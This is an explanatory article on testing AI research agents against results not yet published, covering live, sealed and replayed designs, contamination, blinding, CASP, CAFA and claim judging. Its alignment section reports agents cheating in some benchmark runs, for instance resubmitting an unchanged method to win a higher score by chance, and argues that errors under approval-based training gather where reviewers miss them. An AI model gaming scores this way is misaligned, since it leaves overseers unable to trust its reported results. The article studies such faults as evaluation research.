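# Testing AI research agents against scientific results not yet published

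## What it means to test an AI researcher on results nobody has published

A research agent is an AI system that carries out steps of research by itself, such as reading papers, proposing hypotheses, running analyses or writing proofs. Most consist of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and a harness, which is the code that gives the model tools, prompts and repeated attempts. To test such an agent on unpublished results, testers record its claims and later compare them with findings that were private or did not yet exist when the agent made those claims.

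AI research agents produce several kinds of output. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay on agents in science, describes two of the company's systems. Co-Scientist generates, criticises and ranks hypotheses, and AlphaEvolve generates variations of computer programs and keeps the ones that score best. Other agents write whole papers. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports an experiment in which 35 laboratories let 936 agents work for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies with code and data, about eleven a day, and reviewed each other's work.

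### Why the output is hard to grade

A specialist who reads a scientific idea can judge whether it is plausible, based on what the field already believes and whether the argument is coherent, but language models write plausibly about true and false ideas alike. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, audited three hypotheses in radiation biology from an agent called KOSMOS. One was that cells with more active DNA-damage genes should show a stronger response to radiation in the genes that the protein p53 controls. This is biologically sensible, but the data showed a weak correlation in the opposite direction, and 75.6% of randomly chosen five-gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat count the hypothesis as false, though with only four cell lines the safer reading is that the agent had no evidence for it. Of the other two hypotheses, one gave an ambiguous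 result. The other named two genes, and one of them clearly outperformed random genes, though only on the same dataset that the agent had analysed.

When questions have known answers, grading doesn't depend on the grader's taste, but the model may have memorised the answers. Its training text includes much of the scientific literature, so it may correctly answer a question that researchers settled in 2020 by recalling the result. An examiner cannot tell recall from reasoning from the reply alone. Google DeepMind notes that the mathematicians who ran the First Proof challenge in February 2026 kept their ten research problems unpublished for this reason.

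The remaining option is to test each claim in a laboratory. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a computer can often verify a candidate solution at negligible cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Laboratory tests of agents' ideas therefore tend to be small. Gary Peltz of Stanford University tested five existing drugs against liver scarring in live human cells. Co-Scientist had picked three of the drugs and Peltz the other two. Two of Co-Scientist's picks blocked the scarring, and neither of Peltz's helped. The result is encouraging, but five drugs are far too few to estimate a success rate.

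Testing research ideas takes a lot of labour even when the experiments need only computers. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Each idea took 103 hours on average, and at that rate 936 ideas would take about 96,000 hours. Robotic laboratories speed up experiments, but people still have to establish what the experiments show. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, a 2023 paper in *Nature* credited the autonomous A-Lab with making dozens of new materials in days. A correction followed after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

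### One claim, from registration to verdict

Laboratories already run many experiments for their own reasons. Testers can use the results to check an agent's claims without running new experiments, provided they write the claims down before the results come out.

On 1 March 2027 a team asks a research agent for testable ideas about liver scarring, and the agent returns forty. Number 17 is that blocking enzyme E in mice with chemically damaged livers will shrink the scarred area by at least a fifth compared with untreated mice. This is a *claim*, a statement by the agent that a later result can show to be right or wrong. "Enzyme E plays a role in liver scarring" would be too vague, since almost any finding could seem to confirm it. The team gives the claim a *horizon* of 31 December 2028, the date by which a published result must confirm it for it to count. The team then deposits all forty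 claims and the rules for judging them in a public registry, a step scientists call preregistration.

The model inside the agent has a *training cutoff* of 30 June 2026, meaning its training data should contain nothing from after that date. But the agent can also search the web up to the day it writes its claims. If a laboratory had posted a conference abstract about enzyme E in January 2027, the agent could have found the answer there and repeated it. Testers use *contamination*, or leakage, to mean any route by which the answer, or evidence of it, reaches the model before it makes its claim. Other routes include training data that run later than the developer believes and hints in the team's own instructions.

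In May 2028 a laboratory with no link to the team publishes a mouse experiment in which blocking E reduced the scarred area by 27%. Judges compare the paper with claim 17 under the registered rules. The type of liver damage matches, the reduction exceeds a fifth and the date falls before the horizon, so they record a *hit*, a claim that matches a later result under rules fixed in advance. By the end of 2028 the forty claims have produced six hits, and published results contradict nine others. Nobody has tested the remaining 25, which the team's rules don't count as hits, so the score depends partly on what other laboratories chose to study.

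To judge the agent from a striking success like claim 17, a reader also needs the *denominator*, the number of all claims or attempts, including those that failed or went unreported. Six hits out of forty is 15%. If the team had registered ten batches of forty and published only this one, the denominator would be four hundred, and the 15% would describe only the luckiest batch.

The figure also needs a *base rate*: the share of comparable claims that would come true, or that others would find, without the agent. To estimate it, the team registered forty comparison claims on the same day, made by drawing enzymes at random from the same biochemical pathway. The judges treat these claims the same way. Suppose four of the forty come true, which gives a base rate of 10%. At that rate, forty independent claims chosen without insight would give six or more hits about one time in five, so the team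 cannot yet conclude that its agent beats a random draw.

This was a live test, because the results did not exist when the agent made its claims. In a sealed test, the mouse experiment would already be finished, but the researchers who ran it would keep the results unpublished until the agent had made its claims. In a replayed test, the team would restrict the agent to information from before some past date and score it on results that have appeared since.

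### Who must not know what

Blinding means withholding information that could bias the outcome. It applies here to the model, the people who operate it and the people who judge its claims, and a test can blind one of them but fail to blind another.

Blinding the model means keeping the result from it until the claim is fixed. In a live test, the result comes out after that point, though early hints such as a conference abstract can still reach the model. In a sealed test, blinding depends on how well the people who hold the result keep it secret.

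The operators must be unable to steer the agent towards the result. Suppose someone on the liver team hears from a friend that the mouse experiment is going well, and asks the agent to take another look at enzyme E. The model has seen no data, but claim 17 now reflects what the friend said. The same thing happens less visibly if she runs the agent twenty times and keeps only the runs that mention E.

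Finally, the judges should not know whose claim they are grading. Published findings rarely match a claim word for word, so judges have to decide how close a match is enough, and a judge with hopes or fears about AI may be too generous or too strict without noticing. The usual remedy is to put the agent's claims and the comparison claims into one format and shuffle them.

A case from 2024 had only part of this protection. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team had spent most of a decade working out how certain superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. The bacteria acquire tails from viruses and use them to get into new host species. Before the result was published, Penadés described the problem to Google's Co-Scientist. Within two days the agent returned five ranked explanations, with his team's ranked first. He suspected someone had compromised his computer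 and wrote to Google, which assured him that nobody had looked at it.

That assurance concerns only whether the model was blinded. Penadés knew the answer both when he described the problem and when he judged that the agent's output matched it, and a description can narrow the possible answers without naming the right one. Google DeepMind, which built the agent, chose to report this case, and readers do not know how many times the top explanation was wrong in others. The episode is good evidence that Co-Scientist can arrive at an expert's hypothesis, but how often it does so is unknown.

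### Scoring by opinion and scoring by outcome

These questions matter for AI safety because laboratories already use agents for alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe agents at the AI company Anthropic that devised training methods against faults such as deception, and produced more of them than a person could check by rerunning them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that when developers train agents on human approval, the remaining errors gather where reviewers are least likely to catch them. They add that agents with the same weights and training data may make the same mistakes, so ten agreeing studies can provide little more evidence than one. They support these claims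 with argument rather than measurement, but the stakes they describe are real. In most sciences, later work exposes an error before it does too much harm, whereas developers who trust a mistaken safety assessment may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the flaw.

One way to measure an agent's research judgement is to treat expert opinion as the right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark in which a model sees two proposals for AI safety research, picks the better one and scores when its pick matches an experienced researcher's. Ten researchers graded 135 proposals, all written by the model Claude Opus 4.6, on a scale from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their grades. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which one researcher, with strong confidence, had graded the two proposals at least two points apart. The best model, Anthropic's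 Fable 5, agreed with these labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and no other model did clearly better than chance.

Baig and colleagues used human judgement because much safety research has no result to check against, for instance when a proposal concerns risks from systems that do not exist yet. But before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs, close to chance. In the recorded discussions, the team found that 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Researchers could settle such disagreements with an experiment but not with more votes. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement calculated that the raters had about ten minutes per proposal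 and objected that this was too little for a considered opinion. More time would help, but a model with better judgement than the raters would still lose points whenever it was right and they were wrong.

Si and colleagues obtained scores for the same ideas before and after anyone had tried them. Reviewers first graded written ideas, some from human experts and some from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The 43 researchers then carried out randomly assigned ideas, and 58 reviewers graded the resulting papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. The AI ideas scored higher for overall quality at first, at 5.38 against 4.60 on a ten-point scale, but lower after they were carried out, at 3.41 against 3.97. Their effectiveness scores fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while those of the human ideas barely changed. The steeper fall of the AI ideas is statistically significant,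 but the final reversal is not when each project counts as a single data point. Newer models may well have better ideas, but the early grades were mostly a weak guide to the later ones for human ideas too, so the problem lies in judging proposals rather than in one model. The later grades were still opinions, but they were based on finished experiments.

When a benchmark already measures a fault, researchers can judge an agent's method almost entirely by its results rather than by opinion. In a study by Chen and colleagues, agents had about 30 minutes of training time on one processor for each method, and a separate program then scored the trained model. For each of ten faults, the researchers also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten. For the seven faults on which human researchers had contributed ideas,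 the best agent method also outscored the best human one on the visible benchmarks.

Outcome scores are distorted too, and in this comparison the distortion is large. The agents' figure is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, while the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the maximum biases the figure upwards, and they do not treat the contest as a direct comparison. They also detected and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs. In some of those runs, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

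## Choosing a design: future, sealed or replayed results

The choice of design is mostly a trade-off between waiting time and the risk of contamination. The hypothetical liver-scarring test took 22 months and settled only 15 of its 40 claims. A team that cannot wait that long can score its agent on existing results, but it must then keep the agent from seeing them.

A live test follows the steps of the liver-scarring example, from registration to a verdict at the horizon. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, regard this as the gold standard for testing forecasts, but note that it can take months or years. By then the developer may have replaced the model.

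In a sealed test, testers recruit people who hold unpublished results, ask them who else has seen the data, and turn each result into a question that doesn't give away the answer. The agent replies by a deadline, and the holders give their results to the judges only after that. The First Proof challenge used this design for mathematics.

In a replayed test, testers remove everything published after a chosen past date from the agent's sources, and judges can immediately score its claims against results published since then. The date has to fall after the model's training cutoff, so with a new model there are few results to score against. If the cutoff is June 2026 and the test takes place in December, judges have six months of results. Few biology laboratories get from an idea to a paper in six months, so most of the claims these results support will be ones that somebody was already close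 to confirming.

| | Live test | Sealed test | Replayed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | Months to years | Days to weeks, once testers have found the results | None |
| Number of claims | Unlimited, but other people's research settles only some of them | Usually tens, up to about a hundred | Hundreds or thousands, fewer for new models |
| Exposure to contamination | Lowest, though talks and preprints can give early hints | Low while the holders keep quiet | Highest, since the answers are already public |
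| Cost | Cheap to start, expensive to judge | High, because testers must recruit holders and guard their data | Low, apart from the work of filtering sources by date |
| Does the agent choose its own claims? | Yes | Rarely, since the available results dictate the questions | Yes, but judges can score only what others have since studied |

The last row matters because choosing what to investigate is a large part of research. From the questions in a sealed test, an agent can infer that somebody found the topic worth studying and got an answer. An agent could do well on such questions and still be poor at finding its own questions to study.

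### CASP: structures solved but not released

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994, teams predict that shape from the order of the amino acids. Before CASP, developers tested their methods mostly on published structures. According to *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*, even careful tests of that kind risk biasing the predictions towards the known answer.

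*A Large-Scale Experiment to Assess Protein Structure Prediction Methods* (Moult, Pedersen and colleagues, 1995) describes the first round, for which the organisers asked experimenters for structures that they had solved but not discussed in public, or expected to solve soon. The round was therefore part sealed and part live, and it had the problems of both. The organisers obtained information on 33 proteins, but some structures came too late and others became public too early. Thirty-five teams took part, and 24 proteins received at least one prediction. Because a voluntary test measures only those who take part, the results in the hardest category left out four researchers whom the organisers considered key. Two had declined, and two had agreed but never submitted.

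By 2006 the organisers had solved most of the supply problem because large research centres now provided most of the targets, as Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) explain in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*. The centres deposited finished structures in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, which held them back for three weeks. Most teams had about that long to submit up to five models per protein, and they had to mark one as their best. These rules stop a team from winning just by making more guesses. The organisers released 104 sequences and ended with 95 usable targets. They dropped four because of leaks and the other five because the structures were missing or poor. The assessors did not learn which team was which until they had presented their results to each other and to the organisers.

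CASP's main score, GDT_TS, measures how closely a model fits the experimental structure. A computer lays one over the other and finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their experimental positions. The score is the average of the four percentages. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) write in their overview of the 2020 round, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, that a model scoring above 50 usually has the right overall fold. They put the practical maximum at about 90 because experiments contain errors too.

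In that round, CASP14, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 produced models competitive with experiment for about two-thirds of the targets, and other groups beat it on only four. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), against 2.8 for the next best method.

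*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* describes an online meeting in August 2020, when the assessors knew AlphaFold 2 only as group 427. The group's results were so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, said it was either close to solving the problem or had cheated. In response, a laboratory at the meeting entered a protein of its own as an extra target. AlphaFold 2 scored about 80 on it, and the next best groups scored about 55. Other sealed tests could easily add the same check by reserving a few results from an unannounced source.

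Jumper and colleagues also ran what was in effect a replayed test. They took 3,144 protein chains whose structures had entered the Protein Data Bank after their training data ended, and left out those with close relatives in the training data. The median error was 1.46 ångströms, which is not directly comparable with the CASP figure because it covers whole chains, where a misplaced section adds to the error. But CASP had scored AlphaFold 2 on only 87 protein sections, and the replay showed that it remained accurate on a far larger and less selected sample.

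Sealed results are scarce, and testers can use them only once. CASP obtained 1,300 targets in its first sixteen rounds, about 80 per round, even though it invites the people who provide them to co-author papers. For the 2026 round, it asked providers to keep their data out of papers, preprints and conference materials until the modelling was over. It also asked for proteins that AlphaFold 3 handles badly. Choosing such targets helps find weaknesses, but a lower score in a later round does not necessarily mean a worse method.

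Once the structures are public, the same targets can only be used for replay. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) gave CASP's 2024 targets to twelve general-purpose coding agents. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 with access to sequence and structure databases and 24.1 without. The lower score suggests that the model had not memorised the structures, though they may well have been in its training data. The higher score is harder to interpret, because a database can contain close relatives of a target, or even the target itself, unless testers restrict it by date.

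### CAFA: predict first, then wait for experiments

The Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation, or CAFA, is closer to a live test. Its entrants predict a protein's function rather than its structure, using a standard vocabulary called the Gene Ontology. *A large-scale evaluation of computational protein function prediction* (Radivojac, Clark and colleagues, 2013) reports the first round, in which teams had four months to make predictions for 48,298 proteins whose functions had no experimental support. Eleven months after the predictions closed, 866 of the proteins, fewer than one in fifty, had an experimentally supported function. The organisers scored 54 methods on those 866.

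Each prediction carries a confidence between 0 and 1. Scorers choose a threshold *t* and keep only the predictions at or above it. For each protein, precision is the share of the kept predictions that match a recorded function, and recall is the share of the recorded functions that the method predicted. Scorers average recall over all proteins, and precision over those for which the method made at least one prediction above the threshold. *A large-scale assessment of sequence database search tools for homology-based protein function prediction* gives the formula that combines the two averages:

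F(*t*) = 2 × precision(*t*) × recall(*t*) / (precision(*t*) + recall(*t*))

The maximum F-measure, or Fmax, is the highest value of F at any threshold, and a perfect method scores 1. A very cautious method with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 scores only 0.18, while one with 0.5 for both scores 0.5. Scorers pick the best threshold after seeing the answers, but a user would have to choose it beforehand, so Fmax slightly overstates how well a method would work in practice.

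Radivojac and colleagues also scored two simple methods for comparison. One used BLAST, a standard search tool, to copy functions from proteins with similar sequences. The other gave every protein the same list of functions, ranked by how common they are. For molecular function, BLAST scored 0.38 and the ten best entrants each scored at least 0.468. The organisers also had to discard some easy successes, because for 38% of the proteins scored on molecular function, the most specific recorded function was "protein binding", which they considered uninformative.

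The harder problem is that a missing annotation may only mean that nobody has tested for that function. Suppose a method predicts that a protein cuts RNA, transports RNA and binds zinc. During the waiting period, one laboratory shows that it cuts RNA, and nobody tests the other two predictions. The method's precision for this protein is one third, even if all three predictions are true. Radivojac and colleagues acknowledge that a single experiment is unlikely to reveal everything a protein does. Fmax therefore can't distinguish a method that is wrong from one whose correct predictions haven't been confirmed yet, since both can score low.

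For the third round, in 2016–2017, the organisers commissioned part of the evidence themselves. *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction and new functional annotations* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments that disabled genes across the whole genomes of a yeast and a bacterium, then looked for effects on the formation of biofilms (the slimy layers in which microbes grow) and, in the bacterium, on movement. Together with smaller experiments in fruit flies, these gave new annotations to more than 1,000 genes. When a screen covers every gene, finding no effect for a gene is evidence against a prediction that it has one. Testers of research agents will rarely be able to afford experiments on every claim, but they could pay for experiments on a random sample of the untested ones.

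CAFA also shows that a live test can include results that were already public. Zhou and colleagues explain that proteins gain annotations during the waiting period either because new papers appear or because curators update the databases. A curator may be adding a paper that came out before the prediction deadline. This did little harm when most methods worked from amino acid sequences, but a research agent that reads the literature could have found the paper. Testers should date each result by its first public appearance, not by its entry in a database.

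### Swanson's fish oil and time-sliced evaluation

Replayed tests of scientific ideas have a precedent in literature-based discovery, which looks for unreported connections between findings in different papers. The information scientist Don Swanson started the field in 1986. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, he went through the titles of papers on fish oil and on Raynaud's disease, in which cold reduces blood flow to the fingers and toes. Patients with Raynaud's tended to have thick blood and sticky platelets, and other papers reported that an ingredient of fish oil reduced both. Swanson inferred that fish oil might help these patients, which no published work had shown. *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* reports that medical experiments supported the idea two years later.

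Swanson had in effect passed a live test with one claim. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* observes that researchers who then automated his method mostly checked whether their programs could find his early discoveries again. This is weak evidence, because the developers knew the answer and could adjust the program until it appeared. The check also doesn't count the false leads that the program returns along with the answer. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, a program that ranked candidates by how many intermediate topics they shared with Raynaud's ranked fish oil 1,025th. Checking only whether fish oil was on the list would have counted this as a success, but a scientist reading from the top would probably have given up long before reaching it.

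Time-sliced evaluation tests a program against the literature published after a cutoff date instead of against a single famous case. Researchers run the program on papers published up to, say, the end of 1985, and count how many of its top-ranked connections first appear in later papers. They can score thousands of claims, including those that fail, and compare programs without waiting for new results. The method has spread to other fields. *Evaluating completeness, coherence, and consistency of genome-scale function annotations* imitates CAFA with two releases of a protein database, using the one from June 2023 for training and the one from November 2023 for testing.

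Time-sliced tests still have two weaknesses. Many count a connection as confirmed when both terms appear in the same later paper, even though that paper may report no effect. And as in CAFA, a good idea that nobody has pursued counts as a miss. Testing language models adds a third weakness, which is that the model may have been trained on the later results. A program that counts words in papers up to 1985 uses no data from 1986, but a current model was almost certainly trained on text about fish oil and Raynaud's, and deleting the later papers from its search tool does not remove what it learned in training.

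### Which design to use

A team that wants to know this week which of two models is better should run a replayed test. Both models need the same sources and the same window, which should open after the later of the two release dates. Paleka and colleagues recommend using the release date rather than the stated training cutoff, because models sometimes know of events after that cutoff but cannot have been trained on data from after their release. The test can rank the models, but its absolute scores are not very reliable, and even the ranking can't be trusted if more of the answers have leaked to one model than to the other.

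A claim that an agent can make discoveries calls for a live test. In a live test, the agent has to choose its own questions with no sign that an answer exists, and its developers cannot have tuned it on the outcome. The testers should register comparison claims on the same day as the agent's and plan for most claims to be still untested when the test period ends.

A sealed test is usually the best choice for a high-stakes decision, such as whether to let agents carry out safety research with little human checking, because the test finishes before the decision is made and its answers have never been public. The sealed results should come from several laboratories with no tie to the developer, and the questions should resemble the agent's intended work. If the decision also depends on the agent's choice of questions, a sealed test alone is not enough, and the team should start a live test early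 or keep the decision reversible until one has finished.

Most teams will need to use replayed tests during development and a live or sealed test for the score they report. Developers may change the prompts and the harness every few days, and only replayed tests give results fast enough to check each change. But if they try fifty versions and keep the one with the highest replay score, part of its lead is luck and part is a fit to that set of results. They should therefore freeze the agent before the final test, run that test once, and publish both scores. If the agent does much worse on the final test than on a replay of similar difficulty, the most likely explanations are leakage and overfitting to the replay.

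## Writing claims that can be settled and judging whether they came true

Research agents usually write in paragraphs. In any test design, somebody has to turn those paragraphs into statements that a later result can confirm or contradict, then read the later papers and decide whether each statement came true. Small choices in either step can double or halve an agent's score.

### From free text to a claim

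Take a question that Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, use as an example. Some studies find that gut bacteria shorten the lives of fruit flies, while others find that they lengthen them or make no difference. An agent might explain this by writing that gut bacteria influence ageing in a way that depends on diet. Testers can score that answer only after they have settled six points:

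- Population or system: which flies, and on what diet.
- Intervention: what the experimenters change and what they compare it with, such as flies raised without bacteria.
- Direction or size of the effect: shorter or longer lives, and by how much.
- Horizon: the date by which the result must be public.
- Probability: how likely the agent thinks the claim is to come true.
- What would count against it: the result that would make the claim wrong.

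The table gives three versions of the answer, all with a horizon of 31 December 2028. The percentages are invented to illustrate why more specific claims are less likely to come true.

| Version | Somebody tests it in time | The test agrees | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gut bacteria affect how long fruit flies live. | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 2. On a protein-rich diet, flies with gut bacteria die sooner than germ-free flies. | 60% | 60% | 36% |
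| 3. On a protein-rich diet, female flies with gut bacteria have a median lifespan at least 10% shorter than germ-free females. | 30% | 30% | 9% |

A more specific claim is less likely to be confirmed, partly because more of the possible results would contradict it, which is why a correct one is impressive. But fewer laboratories will also happen to run the right experiment, and that has nothing to do with whether the agent is right. Version 1 is too vague to be useful, and version 3 will probably go untested. A reasonable compromise is to register version 2 as the claim and the 10% threshold as an addition that judges score separately, so that a study of male flies would still settle part of the prediction.

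*ShadowMiner v1* (Choi, 2026) shows this effect in a replayed test of a system that reads AI papers and writes down unsolved problems and hypotheses for solving them. Later papers matched 41 of its 53 problem statements (77%) but only 40 of its 103 hypotheses (39%). The agent's claims and the comparison claims therefore have to be equally specific, and someone who doesn't know which are which should put both into the same template. If the agent's text leaves a field empty, the testers should ask the agent to fill it, because filling it themselves could add knowledge that the agent lacked.

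It also helps to ask for both the probability that somebody will test the claim by the horizon and the probability that the result will support it if they do. If an agent gives only the product of the two, which is 36% for version 2, it may look badly informed about flies when it only misjudged whether laboratories would test the claim.

The last field, which states what would count against the claim, is the easiest to fill in badly. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, had models write proposals in six fields, ending with the result that would support the hypothesis and the one that would falsify it. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism*, use a similar form, and one of their examples shows its limits. The hypothesis is that combining several known techniques will make training language models on human feedback more stable. The expected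 results include smoother reward curves, better scores on mathematics and code, and more diverse output, but the example doesn't specify how large any of these improvements should be. The field for failures warns only that the method may be hard to tune. If only some of the expected improvements appeared, nobody could say whether the hypothesis had failed. Yet the model that graded the system's hypotheses for falsifiability gave them an average of 7.86 out of 10.

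Testers can screen claims for testability before registering them. On the five-point scale in *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026), a 2 means a rough direction for an experiment without clear variables or decision criteria, and a 4 means a clear hypothesis, set-up, metrics and comparison. A claim that scores below 4 is not ready to register. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) gives an example that would pass, a proposal to test whether a repeated mismatch between two signs of kidney function helps predict what happens to patients after intensive care. The proposal specifies the patients, the period and the simpler predictions that the new measure has to beat, and the result would be informative even if the measure added nothing.

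### Predicting that nothing will happen

Agents rarely predict that an effect will be absent. Bao and colleagues invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to assess AI-written hypotheses about their own research questions. A model first extracted each paper's central puzzle, background and hypotheses. Then 26 language models received only the puzzle and background, and each proposed as many hypotheses as the paper had. 5,259 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

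The researchers counted substantive null hypotheses, meaning predictions that an effect or difference does not exist, but not the formal "no difference" hypothesis that accompanies every statistical test. Authors proposed a substantive null in 0.8% of papers, and nearly every model did so in fewer than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors proposed one, none of the models did. In the fruit fly example, the model Gemma 3 12B did propose a null, predicting that bacteria make no difference to lifespan once flies with and without them take in the same nutrients.

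The comparison is not entirely fair to the models because, as Bao and colleagues acknowledge, authors often have preliminary results when they state a hypothesis. But the gap remained when the models also saw the papers' introductions. It also remained for 2026 journal articles without a preprint, where authors predicted a null result in about 1.0% of cases and no model did so in more than 0.35%.

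A set made up entirely of claims that A affects B will get some hits just because the literature also leans toward reporting effects. In 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025, Bao and colleagues found no null statement in the abstracts of 74% of those in medicine and 77% of those in social science. Testers can correct for this by giving the comparison claims the same mix of directions as the agent's. They should also require a fixed share of null claims, say one in five, because otherwise the test won't measure whether the agent can tell which expected effects won't appear.

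A claim of no effect needs a margin, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. "Gut bacteria make no difference" should become "gut bacteria change median lifespan by less than 5%". A study confirms this if its whole confidence interval lies between −5% and 5%, and refutes it if the whole interval lies outside that range. Any other result is inconclusive. Bao and colleagues used this method to check whether scientists who had worked more with AI were more willing to pursue its hypotheses. Willingness changed by −0.007 points for a typical difference in experience, with a 90% interval from −0.031 to 0.018. This interval is well inside the margin of 0.192 points they had set, so they could conclude that experience had no meaningful effect, not just that they had failed to detect one.

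### Matching claims to papers

Once results start to appear, the judging can follow a fixed procedure:

1. Fix the corpus, which means the databases, the dates and the search terms.
2. Search it for each claim and pair the claim with the closest papers, for example the top twenty.
3. Mix in decoy pairs, in which the paper is known not to match the claim.
4. Remove everything that shows who made a claim and when.
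5. Have at least two judges read each pair separately. They should answer two questions: does the paper test the claim, and if so, does the result agree with it?
6. Calculate how often the judges agreed, and only then let them discuss the differences or call in a third judge.
7. Apply the rules for partial matches that the team registered with the claims.

Choi's test was small and had no human judges, but it shows problems that several of these steps can catch. For each hypothesis, the system retrieved up to six later papers, but OpenAI's model o3 read the titles and abstracts of only the first five, so a hypothesis counted as unmatched if its matching paper was sixth. A team can estimate how often it misses matches by running its search on claims whose matching papers it already knows.

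Choi created decoys by pairing all 103 hypotheses with papers on an unrelated topic, and o3 wrongly accepted only one. This shows that o3 doesn't accept every pairing, but not that it can reject a paper that is close but wrong, which is the harder and more common case. Better decoys would come from the same topic and differ in one respect, such as the diet or the direction of the effect. Wang and colleagues tested a judge of research proposals in a similar way, by damaging a single field in one copy of a proposal. The judge preferred the intact copy every time when the damage was obvious, but less reliably when it was subtle.

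It matters to judge separately whether someone pursued an idea and whether it worked, because many tests cover only the first. Choi asked o3 whether a paper takes the same core approach to the same problem, so a match shows only that somebody pursued the idea. Tao and colleagues count the hypothesis about training on human feedback as a hit, noting that the title of a later paper contains its main components. But the hypothesis also included a prediction that the method would beat the standard ones, which matching components can't confirm.

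Most matches are partial, so they need scoring rules. Suppose a paper reports that gut bacteria shorten flies' lives by 7% on a protein-rich diet. This confirms version 2 of the claim but not its 10% addition. If the diet was low in protein, the paper doesn't test the claim, whatever the result. A loose rule can count almost anything as a hit. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) matched AI-generated ideas to later papers by a computed similarity score. At a threshold of 0.93 or lower, nearly every idea matched something. At 0.96, 81% of one system's ideas matched, compared with 42% of a simpler system's. Tao and colleagues required two models in turn to score a match highly, and only 5.8% of their system's hypotheses passed. These tests all concern AI research, but their hit rates cannot be compared.

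### Human and model judges

Model judges are cheap enough to read every pair, and they agree closely when they only have to look something up. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three models judged whether reviews of scientific papers had caught deliberately planted errors. Their verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93, where 1 would mean identical verdicts. Matching a claim to a paper resembles this task only if the claim names its population, intervention and direction of effect. Agreement falls as the criterion becomes vaguer. In *HypoKG* (2026), two model judges correlated at 0.84 on whether an experiment could test a hypothesis, but at 0.67 on whether the hypothesis was proportionate to its evidence.

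Novelty is even harder to judge. None of the models that Bao and colleagues tested as judges gave ratings that correlated with the scientists' ratings at more than 0.35, on novelty or any other quality. The models placed nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas low scores. The models also favoured AI-written hypotheses. On a nine-point scale for novelty, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them an average of 6.67, compared with 4.36 for the authors' own hypotheses.

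The agreement is weak partly because the experts also disagree with each other. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a panel of model judges had a correlation of only 0.39 with expert novelty ratings on 98 proposals, but this was close to the human reference. The researchers had used the same proposals to configure the panel, so the figure may be too high. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' study knew that AI had written the hypotheses, which may have influenced their ratings. Neither result supports letting a model decide on its own whether a claim is new.

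Model judges are also better at ranking agents than at counting hits. In *Before the Action* (2026), two model judges agreed on only 63–68% of individual comparisons but ranked the systems almost identically, because errors largely cancel over many comparisons. A hit count, however, depends on the individual verdicts. Choi showed the 40 matches found by o3 to a second model, GPT-5, which upheld 18. The hit rate is therefore 39% by o3's verdicts alone and about 17% if both models must agree. Asking the same model again is a weaker check. Choi had o3 vote three times on each pair, and its votes were unanimous for 33 of the 40 matches, but GPT-5 rejected 15 of those.

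The order in which a judge sees two proposals can also affect which one it picks. Wang and colleagues had a judge compare 1,200 pairs of proposals twice, swapping the order the second time, and in 250 cases it did not pick the same winner both times.

People are the best available check on whether a model's verdicts are right, though they are slow and expensive and may recognise an AI's style even when its name has been removed. Models can screen all the pairs first, and two specialists can then judge every pair that any model accepts and a random sample of the rest. The sample can be used to estimate how many hits the models missed. The specialists need the full paper because the abstract often leaves out the diet, dose or strain. Mathematical proofs can't be screened this way, so expert referees have to check them, as in First Proof.

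Raw agreement between judges can be misleading when matches are rare. If two judges each accept 5% of pairs at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them, mostly by both saying no. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

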